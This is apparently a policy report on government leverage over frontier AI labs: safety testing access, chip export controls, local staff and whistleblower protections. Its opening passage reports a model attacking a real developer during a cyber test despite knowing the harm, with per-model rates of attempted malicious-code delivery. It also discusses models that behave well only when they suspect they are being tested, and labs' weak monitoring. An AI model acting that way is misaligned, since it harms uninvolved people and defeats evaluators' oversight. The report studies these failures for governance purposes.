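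Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether Mythos 5 had honestly mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise. They replayed the moment before the attack in a simulation, adding more and more evidence to the model's notes that the maintainer was a real and uninvolved person. With 16 such additions, the model still attacked every time, although when asked directly it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. A note telling it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. They concluded that the model was probably engaging in a form of "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it carry on with the task.

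They then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
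| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Anthropic's newer models look far better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved training may be part of the reason. The institute is more cautious because the newer models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 did so unprompted in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse in real use, and the published figures can't separate the effect of this suspicion from that of better training. The result for GPT-6 Astra is also uncertain, because in 89% of runs it stated that its tools were returning made-up results.

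The institute has made the most definite changes since July. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests, and it is adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run. By the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the institute had also scanned about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour. It is giving METR the July records for an independent review. The institute has kept its access to the models, and the October study again ran every model with its cyber classifiers off.

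Other governments should expect labs to cite this incident. Anthropic could reasonably refuse to give an unfiltered model to a ministry that can't contain it, and a ministry would be responsible if its test damaged someone's network. Any request for unfiltered access should therefore describe the test environment and name the person who can shut it down.

### How the EU got access to Mythos

The institute published its evaluation of Mythos Preview in April 2026, the same month Anthropic announced the model. The European Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also wanted access, because a model that finds software flaws faster than people can repair them threatens European networks as much as British ones. Anthropic met with the Commission several times without agreeing to share the model. According to press reports in May, OpenAI offered the EU access to a cyber model of its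 own, which made Anthropic's reluctance more conspicuous. In June, Anthropic agreed to share the model, but the EU didn't get access until around September. US export controls probably explain part of that delay.

How much the EU gained depends on the terms of access, which are less clear from the public record than these dates. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation through Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. An agency that receives a model this way can usefully look for flaws in its own software, but it learns little about Anthropic's safeguards. A safety tester would also need access to the model's reasoning and to several versions of the model, as well as permission to publish.

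On paper, the powers the Commission gained in August let it demand more access than Britain has ever negotiated. Legal powers also apply to labs that would rather not cooperate, whereas a voluntary agreement covers only the models a lab chooses to share.

Voluntary access has so far been faster and has come earlier in a model's life. The institute has tested models before release, while it is doubtful that the AI Act lets the Commission do so. Testing also depends more on cooperation than handing over documents does, because testers need the lab's engineers to explain odd results and fix broken connections. Engineers answering a legal demand will probably route every reply through a lawyer. The EU's better option may be to negotiate first and keep its power to compel access for labs that stall. A lab that refused a voluntary test would then risk a compulsory one, which Britain can't threaten.

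### What outsiders can verify

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of how much an outsider can establish with different levels of access. These reports explain why Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of the February report, using some non-public material, and judged that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

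In October METR examined the August report's case that the risk from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put much less weight on the safeguards or the training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

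The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A government that relies on published summaries is therefore likely to be too optimistic. An expert who reads the full document can find gaps in the argument, but not facts that the lab left out. The report also covered events only up to 15 July, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, so it stopped ten days before the British incident began.

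METR had much more access for its next review, which covered automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but this time it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. An outsider needs extensive internal data to dispute such a judgement, and the AI Office will rarely have that data if it sees only the reports that labs submit under the Code.

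The terms of publication also changed. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, though it removed nothing. It could redact non-public information from the November review, but METR had the right to disclose whether it had done so and whether the redactions mattered to the findings. METR also has an agreement to investigate break-ins during Anthropic's own testing. Anthropic says the initial period is eight weeks, during which its employees may share confidential information with the investigators. A government could ask for the same right to disclose redactions and the same access to confidential information, and a lab that has already granted both to a non-profit would find it awkward to call them impossible.

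### Whether labs value the findings or only tolerate the tests

Supporters of voluntary testing think labs change what they do because the institutes give them useful information. The jailbreak work fits this view. OpenAI and Anthropic gave British testers internal details that no law required them to share, kept doing so for more than a year and fixed the problems the testers found. Anthropic also kept working with the institute after an incident that embarrassed both of them, which it could have used as a reason to withdraw if it saw the tests as a mere courtesy.

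Sceptics answer that labs agree only when they have little to lose. A jailbreak report helps a lab fix a fault it already wants to fix, and giving a small team a few weeks of access costs almost nothing compared with the revenue from a new model. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without waiting for a test that might have delayed it, and OpenAI released GPT-5 with a known vulnerability. No lab has publicly said that it cancelled or postponed a release at a foreign institute's request.

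The lack of public examples does not show that the institute has never persuaded a lab to delay a release. If a lab spent another two weeks on its safeguards at the institute's request, the lab would not want to publicise the problem and the institute would want to protect its access, so some such cases may well exist. Large concessions are less likely to have stayed secret, because a lab that had given up a month of sales at a foreign government's request would probably mention it when it next argued against regulation.

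On the evidence so far, the supporters are right that an institute can expect a lab to fix a specific weakness in its safeguards if the repair won't delay a launch. But the sceptics are also right that it can't expect a lab to hold back a model over a worrying pattern of behaviour unless the lab's own staff have reached the same view.

A ministry could gain a little more influence by negotiating a better agreement. It could ask the lab to answer every serious finding in writing before release, saying what it changed or why it changed nothing, and could reserve the right to publish whether the lab answered. Each answer would take perhaps a few days of staff time, and a named executive would have read the warning before deciding to go ahead with the release.

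## Restricting chips and chipmaking equipment

Britain can test a frontier model only if the lab agrees, but a few governments control goods that labs need. Companies in the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan make AI chips or the machines and materials used to produce them, and each government could block exports. No government is publicly known to have done this to change a lab's safety practices. But governments have restricted chips, machines and minerals for other reasons, and those cases give some idea of how well such a threat might work.

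### From design to data centre

Frontier labs train and run their models on accelerators, chips built for the huge number of simple calculations AI needs. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them, though Google and Amazon also design their own. Chip designers rely on specialised software, mostly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, the US-based arm of a German group. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan to be manufactured.

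TSMC coats a silicon wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive material, and a lithography machine projects part of the design onto it. TSMC then washes away the softened resist, etches the pattern and repeats the process for the next layer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. ASML in turn relies on other companies, as Dylan describes in *Challenges to Chokepoints*. Only the German company Zeiss makes the machines' mirrors, and ASML's Californian subsidiary Cymer builds the light source with lasers from Trumpf, another German company. Japanese companies supply most of the advanced photoresist, and Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that apply it.

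An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. Two of the three suppliers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. TSMC joins the memory to the processor in a step called advanced packaging, and other manufacturers build the packaged chips into servers for data centres.

The shares below are mostly from Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, and were current in July 2026. The photoresist figure is a common industry estimate.

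| Stage | Main suppliers | Share | Government that can refuse exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | 74% together | United States |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia | 86% | United States |
| EUV machines | ASML | 100% | Netherlands |
| EUV mirrors | Zeiss | 100% | Germany |
| Advanced photoresist | Several Japanese companies | About 90% | Japan |
| Most advanced processors | TSMC | 92% made in Taiwan | Taiwan |
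| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, then Samsung and Micron | 57% for SK Hynix | South Korea |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | 90% | Taiwan |
| Gallium, a metal used in some chips | Chinese refiners | 99% | China |

The Taiwanese figure for processors is from a 2021 source and is probably too high now that TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona. South Korea has a strong position in memory but not a monopoly. Akimitsu's figures imply that Samsung and Micron each have a little over a fifth of the market, and Micron is American, although it makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan.

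### What each government can legally withhold

A government normally stops a shipment by refusing an export licence. The Netherlands has required licences for ASML's more precise machines since 2023. EU law lets member states add their own export controls on public security or human rights grounds. Germany has the same power, but Zeiss sells its mirrors to a customer in another EU country, and goods normally move freely inside the EU.

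Japan requires licences to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment under its foreign exchange and trade law. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, it also tightened controls on exports of photoresist and two other chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Taiwan and South Korea require licences to export strategic technology, and South Korea also controls the transfer of memory chip designs abroad.

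Legislators wrote most of these laws with weapons and hostile states in mind. To use one against a lab, a minister would have to argue that the lab's carelessness threatens public security. The summer's break-ins make this easier to argue, but a court might not accept it if the buyer is TSMC, which has done nothing wrong. World trade rules also generally prohibit export bans, but governments broadly interpret the exception for essential security interests.

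The United States has two rules that extend its export controls to goods made abroad. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign product falls under US export law if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%. The US has reduced that share to 0% for some chipmaking machines, so one controlled part is enough. The foreign direct product rule can cover a product with no American parts if its maker used American technology or software to produce it. Since nearly every advanced chip depends on American design software or tools, the US can claim authority over most of the supply chain.

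Both rules let the US forbid a sale, but neither lets it force a company to make one. If the Netherlands refused to license a machine for Taiwan, the US couldn't use export law to overrule the refusal. But it could stop Cymer from sending light sources to ASML, which would then have no EUV machines to sell to anyone. US rules also weaken any threat outside governments might make to sell more to China unless the US cooperates.

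The US government has recently begun to control how chips are used as well as where they are located. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Taiwan could in principle copy this approach and refuse chips to any data centre that serves a particular lab, but it would need American cloud companies to disclose who is renting their chips.

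### How long a refusal takes to reach a lab

The effect of refusing to ship goods depends heavily on how far up the data centre's supply chain the goods are. The dates below assume that a government stops shipments on 1 January 2027. They are rough estimates, based on about four months to process an advanced wafer and another two or three to package the chips and build the servers.

| Shipment refused | When labs would get fewer new chips | Why |
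|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | January or February 2027 | Only assembly and transport remain |
| Memory | Spring 2027 | TSMC uses up its stock, then stops packaging |
| Photoresist | Summer 2027 | Stocks last a few months, and finished wafers still need packaging |
| Parts and servicing for EUV machines | Gradually during 2027 | Machines break down or lose precision |
| New EUV machines | Spring 2028 or later | The factory would have needed months to install and test them |

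The fastest way for the Netherlands to disrupt chip production is to stop ASML from servicing its machines. Dylan notes that ASML's engineers work alongside the machines and that some repairs depend on skills they can only learn from experience. Without those engineers, a factory could lose output from machines it already owns, while a refusal to sell new machines would only slow its expansion.

These refusals don't affect the chips that labs already have. Accelerators can run for years, so a lab that received no more of them could still operate the model that worried the foreign government. It could even train a new one by diverting chips from serving paying customers. But its computing capacity would stop growing, which matters a great deal because, by an estimate Akimitsu cites, the computing used for training in the industry has doubled roughly every six months.

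Withholding new lithography machines is almost useless for influencing a particular release because the effect is delayed. Labs replace their models within months, while a refused machine would affect models that no lab has yet planned. Withholding memory or finished chips would take effect soon enough to matter, but only South Korea and Taiwan control those supplies, and both depend on the US for their defence.

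### Dutch machines and American pressure

The negotiations over ASML's sales to China between 2022 and 2024 are the best-documented test of how much leverage a chokepoint gives a government. A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain controlled by so few suppliers that their government can cut off other countries. Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK's AI Security Institute, interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials who took part in the negotiations.

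The US wanted the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines to China. These are less advanced than extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which ASML has never shipped there, but can still make fairly advanced chips. The governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023, and in June the Dutch announced that exports of the most precise models would require a licence. They then issued licences that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023.

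The US was unhappy about this. In October 2023 it applied the 0% rule to some less precise Dutch machines, and the Netherlands revoked several licences the following January. In September 2024 the Netherlands adopted the American limits, which returned control over those machines to the Dutch government. In under two years, the US had got most of what it had asked for. To get it, the US had first restricted its own toolmakers, which lost sales in China while ASML was still free to sell there.

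An American official described that early sacrifice at the time as a "down payment" on a wider agreement, which suggests that Dutch leverage won it. Dylan is sceptical, because the US would have imposed those controls only if it expected them to slow Chinese chipmaking. The long Dutch timetable was also part of the deal. One former US official said that using the foreign direct product rule from the start would have been "very easy". The Americans held back mainly because they valued their alliances, and partly because they feared that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. No former US official cited fear of Dutch retaliation.

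Officials looking back have some reason to exaggerate how much control they had, and a few weeks of interviews can't rule out that ASML's importance made the Americans more patient. But the finding is discouraging for anyone who wants to use ASML to put pressure on a lab. The Netherlands was trying to resist a change to its own policy, which should be easier than getting an American company to change its conduct.

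The dispute has since worsened. A bill introduced in April 2026, the MATCH Act, would give allies 150 days to match US restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China. If they refused, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to their equipment, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026) reports that the Dutch trade minister told parliament his country would "not be dictated to". ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales this year.

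The Dutch have responded mostly by lobbying. *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026) describes the parliament's appeal to American lawmakers in early December, while the prime minister sought support from other European countries. If the bill passes, the government plans to consider countermeasures with the EU and ask Washington not to enforce it, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma (2026), in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*). The plan to ask suggests that the government may not be confident in its chokepoint.

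### Taiwan, Nexperia and rare earths

In September 2025, Taiwan moved to restrict chip exports to South Africa because South Africa had downgraded Taiwan's representative office and told it to leave the capital, Pretoria. Taiwan announced that 47 chip-related products would need approval before export, then suspended the measure two days later, before it took effect, when South Africa asked for talks. South Africa did not announce that it would restore the office's status, so Taiwan gained little beyond the talks. Taiwan also put few sales at risk, since South Africa buys few of its chips. But South African officials pointed out that their country supplies metals the chip industry needs, hinting that it might restrict those exports in a longer dispute.

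The Nexperia dispute lasted longer and did more damage. Nexperia is a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars and electronics, owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economics minister used a 1952 emergency law for the first time, barring changes to Nexperia's assets, technology, business and staff for a year (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The minister could also block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia's future in Europe. In *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), the Government of the Netherlands cited serious problems with how the company was run.

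The Dutch government wanted its order to keep Nexperia's chips available in Europe, but China responded in early October by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and carmakers on several continents soon ran short of parts. After China began allowing shipments again, the minister suspended the order on 19 November, calling the suspension "a constructive step" in the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

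Nexperia has since split into two. Its factories in Germany and Britain make wafers, while the Dongguan plant in China used to assemble about 70% of its shipments. Each half now withholds supplies from the other. Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* reports that the Chinese arm began using local wafers within about a year and expects its three main product lines to have a fully Chinese supply chain by the end of 2026. This is the company's own account, and it has an incentive to sound confident. But *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that the Dutch half is seeking $2 billion in damages over an alleged rival supply chain in China, which suggests that the replacement is real. However, Nexperia's simple chips are much easier to replace than an EUV machine.

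China's restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and some chipmaking equipment, have been the most successful of these controls. China began requiring export licences for seven of them in April 2025, soon after the US raised tariffs. That October it added five more and extended its rules to foreign products made with Chinese material. Licence applications for material used in advanced chips, or in AI with potential military uses, would need individual review.

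China got some of the relief it wanted from American tariffs and technology restrictions. In November 2025 the US lowered a tariff and, for a year, suspended a rule that had extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by blacklisted firms. In return, China suspended the October controls, and in November 2026 it extended that pause to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). The April licences remain in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). China also extended its suspension of a ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US to 27 January 2027, but it still forbids sales to American military users (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)).

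The short extensions maintain the threat, but China loses customers as a result. Its exports of rare-earth magnets fell by about three quarters in the year to May 2025. The US government bought a stake in an American mining company and guaranteed it a minimum price. Building enough refineries outside China will take years, so China has time to use the threat again.

### Why a chokepoint looks like leverage

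The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out the theory behind these disputes in a 2019 article on "weaponized interdependence". Global trade and finance run through a few central hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect.

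Chips seem to fit the theory very well. Akimitsu measures how concentrated each stage of the AI supply chain is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the suppliers' market shares. The index reaches 10,000 when one supplier has the whole market, and US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The use of frontier models scores about 1,150, advanced packaging 8,100 and EUV machines 10,000. Customers can switch from one AI lab to another, but TSMC can buy EUV machines from only one supplier.

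Akimitsu's analysis also explains why a supplier's government can't achieve much by raising the price. For a small increase, the percentage rise in a product's cost equals the percentage rise in the input's price multiplied by the input's share of that cost. If gallium makes up 0.1% of a component's cost and its price increases tenfold, the component costs only 0.9% more, assuming the maker uses the same amount. But if the maker can't get any gallium, it can't make the component. An export tax on such an input would therefore barely affect a lab's costs, and to influence the lab the government would have to threaten to stop supply.

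Cutting off a lab's access to chips would hurt it far more than losing its customers in any one country. A supplier's government could also use the threat of restrictions to influence training and internal deployment, which product regulators find hardest to control. However, the government may be unlikely to carry out the threat.

### Why the threat is hard to carry out

A government that withholds a crucial product usually hurts its own company first. ASML's EUV machines start at about $220 million each, according to *Technological Chokepoints* (Sim, Smith and Kakkad, 2026). Sim and colleagues estimate that ASML sells about 40 of its most advanced systems a year, while Dylan estimates about 70 EUV machines, so a complete halt would cost the company at least $9 billion to $15 billion a year. Sim and colleagues warn that cutting off a key market could, at the extreme, destroy ASML. TSMC is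 also exposed, because it earns about three quarters of its revenue from North American customers.

The company may also resist restrictions. Dylan writes that in 2023 Dutch ministers were surprised by how many machines ASML was selling to China. Sim and colleagues add that founders may avoid building companies in a country that treats businesses as instruments of foreign policy.

The US can retaliate in ways that smaller countries can't match, from tariffs to withdrawing military protection. Dylan concludes that a middle power has real leverage only if it meets three conditions:

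1. The leading power can't easily replace what the middle power controls.
2. Losing it would cost the leading power more than it costs the middle power.
3. The middle power can withstand retaliation for long enough.

The Netherlands meets the first condition but, on Dylan's evidence, fails the other two. Taiwan could do enormous damage to the American economy, but it would risk losing the support of the country most likely to help defend it. China came closest to meeting all three over rare earths, but it is a great power, so its success is weak evidence of what the Netherlands or South Korea could do.

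A threat may also work only once. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance based on a June 2026 workshop, says such leverage may be a "depreciating asset" because suppliers and customers diversify after a country uses it. After Japan's restrictions in 2019, South Korea helped its companies find or make alternatives to Japanese chemicals. This objection is weaker for EUV machines, which would take years to replace, but a few years is not long for a government that wants to influence labs throughout the development of advanced AI.

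A coalition could avoid some of these problems. If the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all made the same demand, the US would struggle to replace them all or punish them all equally. But every member would have to accept heavy losses to change the conduct of a few American companies, and the US could offer any one member an exemption.

Even a successful coalition would have trouble targeting its restrictions at labs' safety practices. ASML sells to chipmakers, which supply Nvidia, which sells to cloud companies, which rent to labs. Blocking ASML's sales would affect the most careful lab as much as the most reckless, and would also affect people buying phones. It could also make some safety practices more expensive. Monitoring like OpenAI's takes extra computing, and a lab short of chips might well cut back on it.

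Governments that do have leverage may prefer to use it for goals other than safety. The Stanford memo finds that international debates about controlling AI rarely focus on catastrophic risks. When the US blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model, governments elsewhere worried mainly that Washington could cut them off. A country willing to risk its chip industry would probably demand guaranteed access to models before it demanded better testing of them.

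### Smaller uses of the same position

Sim and colleagues recommend that a country keep a chokepoint as a deterrent, within a coalition of allies, rather than use it routinely. For lab safety, this would mean using it only if the US retaliates against a country for fining a lab. The threat is more believable in that case because the country would be defending itself.

A supplier's government could also license accelerators on condition that the buyer reports which data centre receives them and which companies rent large numbers of them. If each accelerator sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, would need about 13,000 of them for three months. Nobody can easily hide an order of that size from chipmakers.

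Taiwan is best placed to ask for such reports, since almost every advanced accelerator passes through TSMC. Taiwan could share them with the AI Office, which could compare them with what labs declare about their training runs. Nvidia and the cloud companies would object to revealing their customers, and the US might forbid them to answer. The reports also couldn't show whether a lab had tested its model properly. But Taiwan could ask for them without stopping any shipments, so it would risk much less than it would with a ban.

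## Using local staff, offices and data centres

A lab's foreign offices and data centres remain under local law for as long as the lab uses them, whereas Taiwan has little say over what a buyer does with a chip after shipping it. Britain has the most leverage of this kind, because Google DeepMind has its head office in London and both OpenAI and Anthropic do research there. But governments have mostly treated these offices and data centres as investments to attract, and there is little public sign that they have asked for safer practices in return.

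### What a lab puts within reach

A lab that opens an office abroad usually sets up a local company with its own bank account, documents and employees. A data centre also puts machines in the country, and perhaps a copy of a model's weights.

| What the lab has locally | What the local government can do | How quickly the lab can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales office | Fine the local company, take money from its account, demand its documents | Weeks |
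| Research staff | Question them, apply employment law, protect those who report danger | Years for the people, but days for their projects |
| Rented computing | Regulate the company that owns the building | Hours for the work, though the lab may still owe rent |
| Its own data centre | Control planning permission, power and security | Months for the chips, never for the building |
| A copy of the weights | Search or seize the machines, with a warrant | Minutes, by deleting it remotely |

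Governments have put pressure on technology companies through their local staff before. In September 2021 Google and Apple removed a Russian opposition group's voting app from their Russian stores after the authorities threatened to prosecute their local employees. In August 2024 the social network X closed its Brazilian office, saying that a judge had threatened to arrest its legal representative. Closing the office protected the staff, but the judge then blocked X throughout Brazil. X still wanted its Brazilian users, and within six weeks of the block it had appointed a new representative and paid its fines.

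A democracy shouldn't threaten employees to win a dispute with their employer. Doing so would also be self-defeating, since a lab that feared such threats would keep its senior staff in other countries.

### Where the researchers are

China now has more of the world's leading published AI researchers than the United States. The Economist sampled 600 papers from the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, and found that about 37% of the researchers worked for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. Half had begun their studies in China, up from 29% in 2019. These figures probably understate the American labs' strength, because their staff publish much less than they used to.

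American institutions also keep most of their foreign researchers. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) traced 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere.

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. According to Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), more AI workers now move from the US to Europe than the other way, for the first time in years. Germany has more than 17,000 AI researchers and engineers, but few of them work for a frontier lab, so a large national workforce gives a government little direct influence over these labs.

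The labs' own foreign offices matter more, and the biggest is DeepMind's in the UK, which employs about 2,000 people, according to the British Business Excellence Awards website. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* estimates that the lab had 4,013 employees worldwide in early 2026, with 56% in North America, which would leave fewer than 1,800 everywhere else. The two figures can't both be right, but either would make Britain by far the lab's most important foreign base.

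OpenAI calls London its largest international research hub, as Computing's *UK AI ambitions hit as OpenAI pauses major Stargate investment* notes, though it had only about 30 researchers there when it announced plans to expand. Anthropic has more than 200 staff in the city and is moving to an office with room for 800, according to City AM's *UK chief executives scramble as Anthropic expands London AI hub*.

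Britain's influence over DeepMind may be shrinking. In August 2026 Demis Hassabis, who is based in London, stepped down as chief executive to become chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, took over daily operations. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers described this as a shift of power to California. Google disputed that and said much of the leadership would stay in London. British ministers can still ask Hassabis to a meeting at short notice, but the meeting will achieve less if the person who decides when to release a model is in California.

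DeepMind's share of European research hiring is also falling. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) cites figures from the data company Zeki, which show that DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires Zeki counted in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% three years later. A quarter of those who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic. This isn't necessarily bad for Britain, because if those who leave stay in London, the government will gain influence over the labs that hire them as it loses influence over DeepMind.

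### Visas and public money

A government could try to weaken a careless lab by offering its researchers visas, but those most likely to accept may be the ones who worry most about safety. Alex Turner, who worked on DeepMind's AI safety team, resigned in June over Google's contract to supply its Gemini models to the Pentagon for classified work. Google lost an internal critic and, as far as is publicly known, kept the contract.

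Visa policy is also an imprecise way to influence labs' safety practices. Interface reports that French visas for salaried workers fell by almost 16% in 2025, while visas in France's special category for skills and talent rose by only 1.4%. Such figures don't show whether a lab tested its models differently after people moved, and no well-known case links the two.

Building a rival lab would cost far more. In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, Leicht estimated that a group of allied countries would need about $500 billion over four years to build a competitive frontier model. They would also need about 3 million Nvidia Blackwell-class chips and, at first, American coding agents, because researchers would work much more slowly without them. The United States could withhold both the chips and the agents. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen. If it did, existing labs would lose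 more by delaying a model, so the new competitor could reduce safety unless it persuaded customers to demand more care.

Governments can also fund safety research, which is cheaper. Britain's AI Security Institute launched a fund of about £15 million in July 2025 for research on keeping advanced models under control. It also gives away Inspect, its software for testing models, which other governments' institutes and independent testers have adopted. If a lab adopts a publicly funded method because it works, the lab becomes safer, but the government gains no leverage over it.

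Joint research can create a conflict of interest too. When Britain announced its research partnership with DeepMind, Fortune (2025) asked whether the institute could still test DeepMind's models objectively. William Isaac, a director at the company, said that the research was separate from its other dealings with the institute and that the results would be public. A ministry could reduce the risk further by keeping researchers and testers in different teams.

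### Protecting employees who report danger

How safely employees can report a failed test or an escaped agent depends on where they work.

Suppose an engineer in DeepMind's London office learns that managers have hidden a dangerous test result. British law protects her from dismissal and other retaliation if she reasonably believes that her report is in the public interest and shows one of several listed kinds of wrongdoing, as a minister explained in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026). Danger to health or safety is on the list. Her contract can't remove this protection, and an employment tribunal can award unlimited compensation if Google dismisses her for speaking up. But the law works best when a worker reports to her employer or an officially listed body, so the British government could help by listing the AI Security Institute.

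The UK Parliament's *Office of the Whistleblower Bill*, proposed by a backbench MP, would go further by creating an independent office to direct investigations and order redress. Backbench bills rarely become law.

An engineer in Dublin could report a breach of the AI Act anonymously through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which also lets her attach documents and answer follow-up questions. Contractors, shareholders and board members can use it too (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The tool opened in November 2025, but EU protection against retaliation covers reports under the Act only from 2 August 2026 (Law Society of Ireland, *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*). Karl Koch, who founded an organisation for AI whistleblowers, says in Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* that older EU product safety rules may already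 have protected some reports.

An engineer in San Francisco could probably send the same report, but European law would do little to help her if she lost her job. California's frontier AI law protects certain safety staff who report to their managers, the state's attorney general or federal authorities, but it does not mention foreign regulators. This is a serious gap because most of the people who know what happens inside OpenAI and Anthropic work in California, and the Commission can offer them little more than anonymity.

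In the best-known case, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, although the law "offered scant protection", according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The reversal changed how OpenAI treats departing staff, which makes later warnings more likely, but did not directly affect how the company tests models. Outsiders can't tell whether the European reporting tool has done any better, because a confidential report could have prompted some of the AI Office's questions without the public knowing.

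A group of DeepMind's London staff also began seeking union recognition in May 2026 because of the Pentagon contract. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's public conciliation service. A British tribunal can impose recognition if enough staff support it, but that would only require Google to bargain over pay, hours and holidays. Google could still refuse to discuss model safety or military work if the union raised them.

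### Stopping founders from leaving and companies from being sold

China has gone much further than any democracy could. Press reports in early 2025 said its authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. China's treatment of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, shows that it can still act after people have moved.

Manus began as a Chinese start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion and said that no Chinese owners would remain. China's commerce ministry announced a review on 8 January 2026. In March officials called the two founders to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving the country (Quartz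 2026, citing Reuters). Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) reports that China ordered the companies on 27 April to undo the completed sale.

The White House promised to defend American technology companies against "undue foreign interference", but Meta complied with China's block on its Manus deal. By June Meta had cut Manus off from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). In August Manus announced that it would operate independently again and delete some users' data from its months under Meta. Its founders are back in control, though China Money Network's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After China Blocks Meta’s $2 Billion Deal* (2026) says it is still unclear who will own it.

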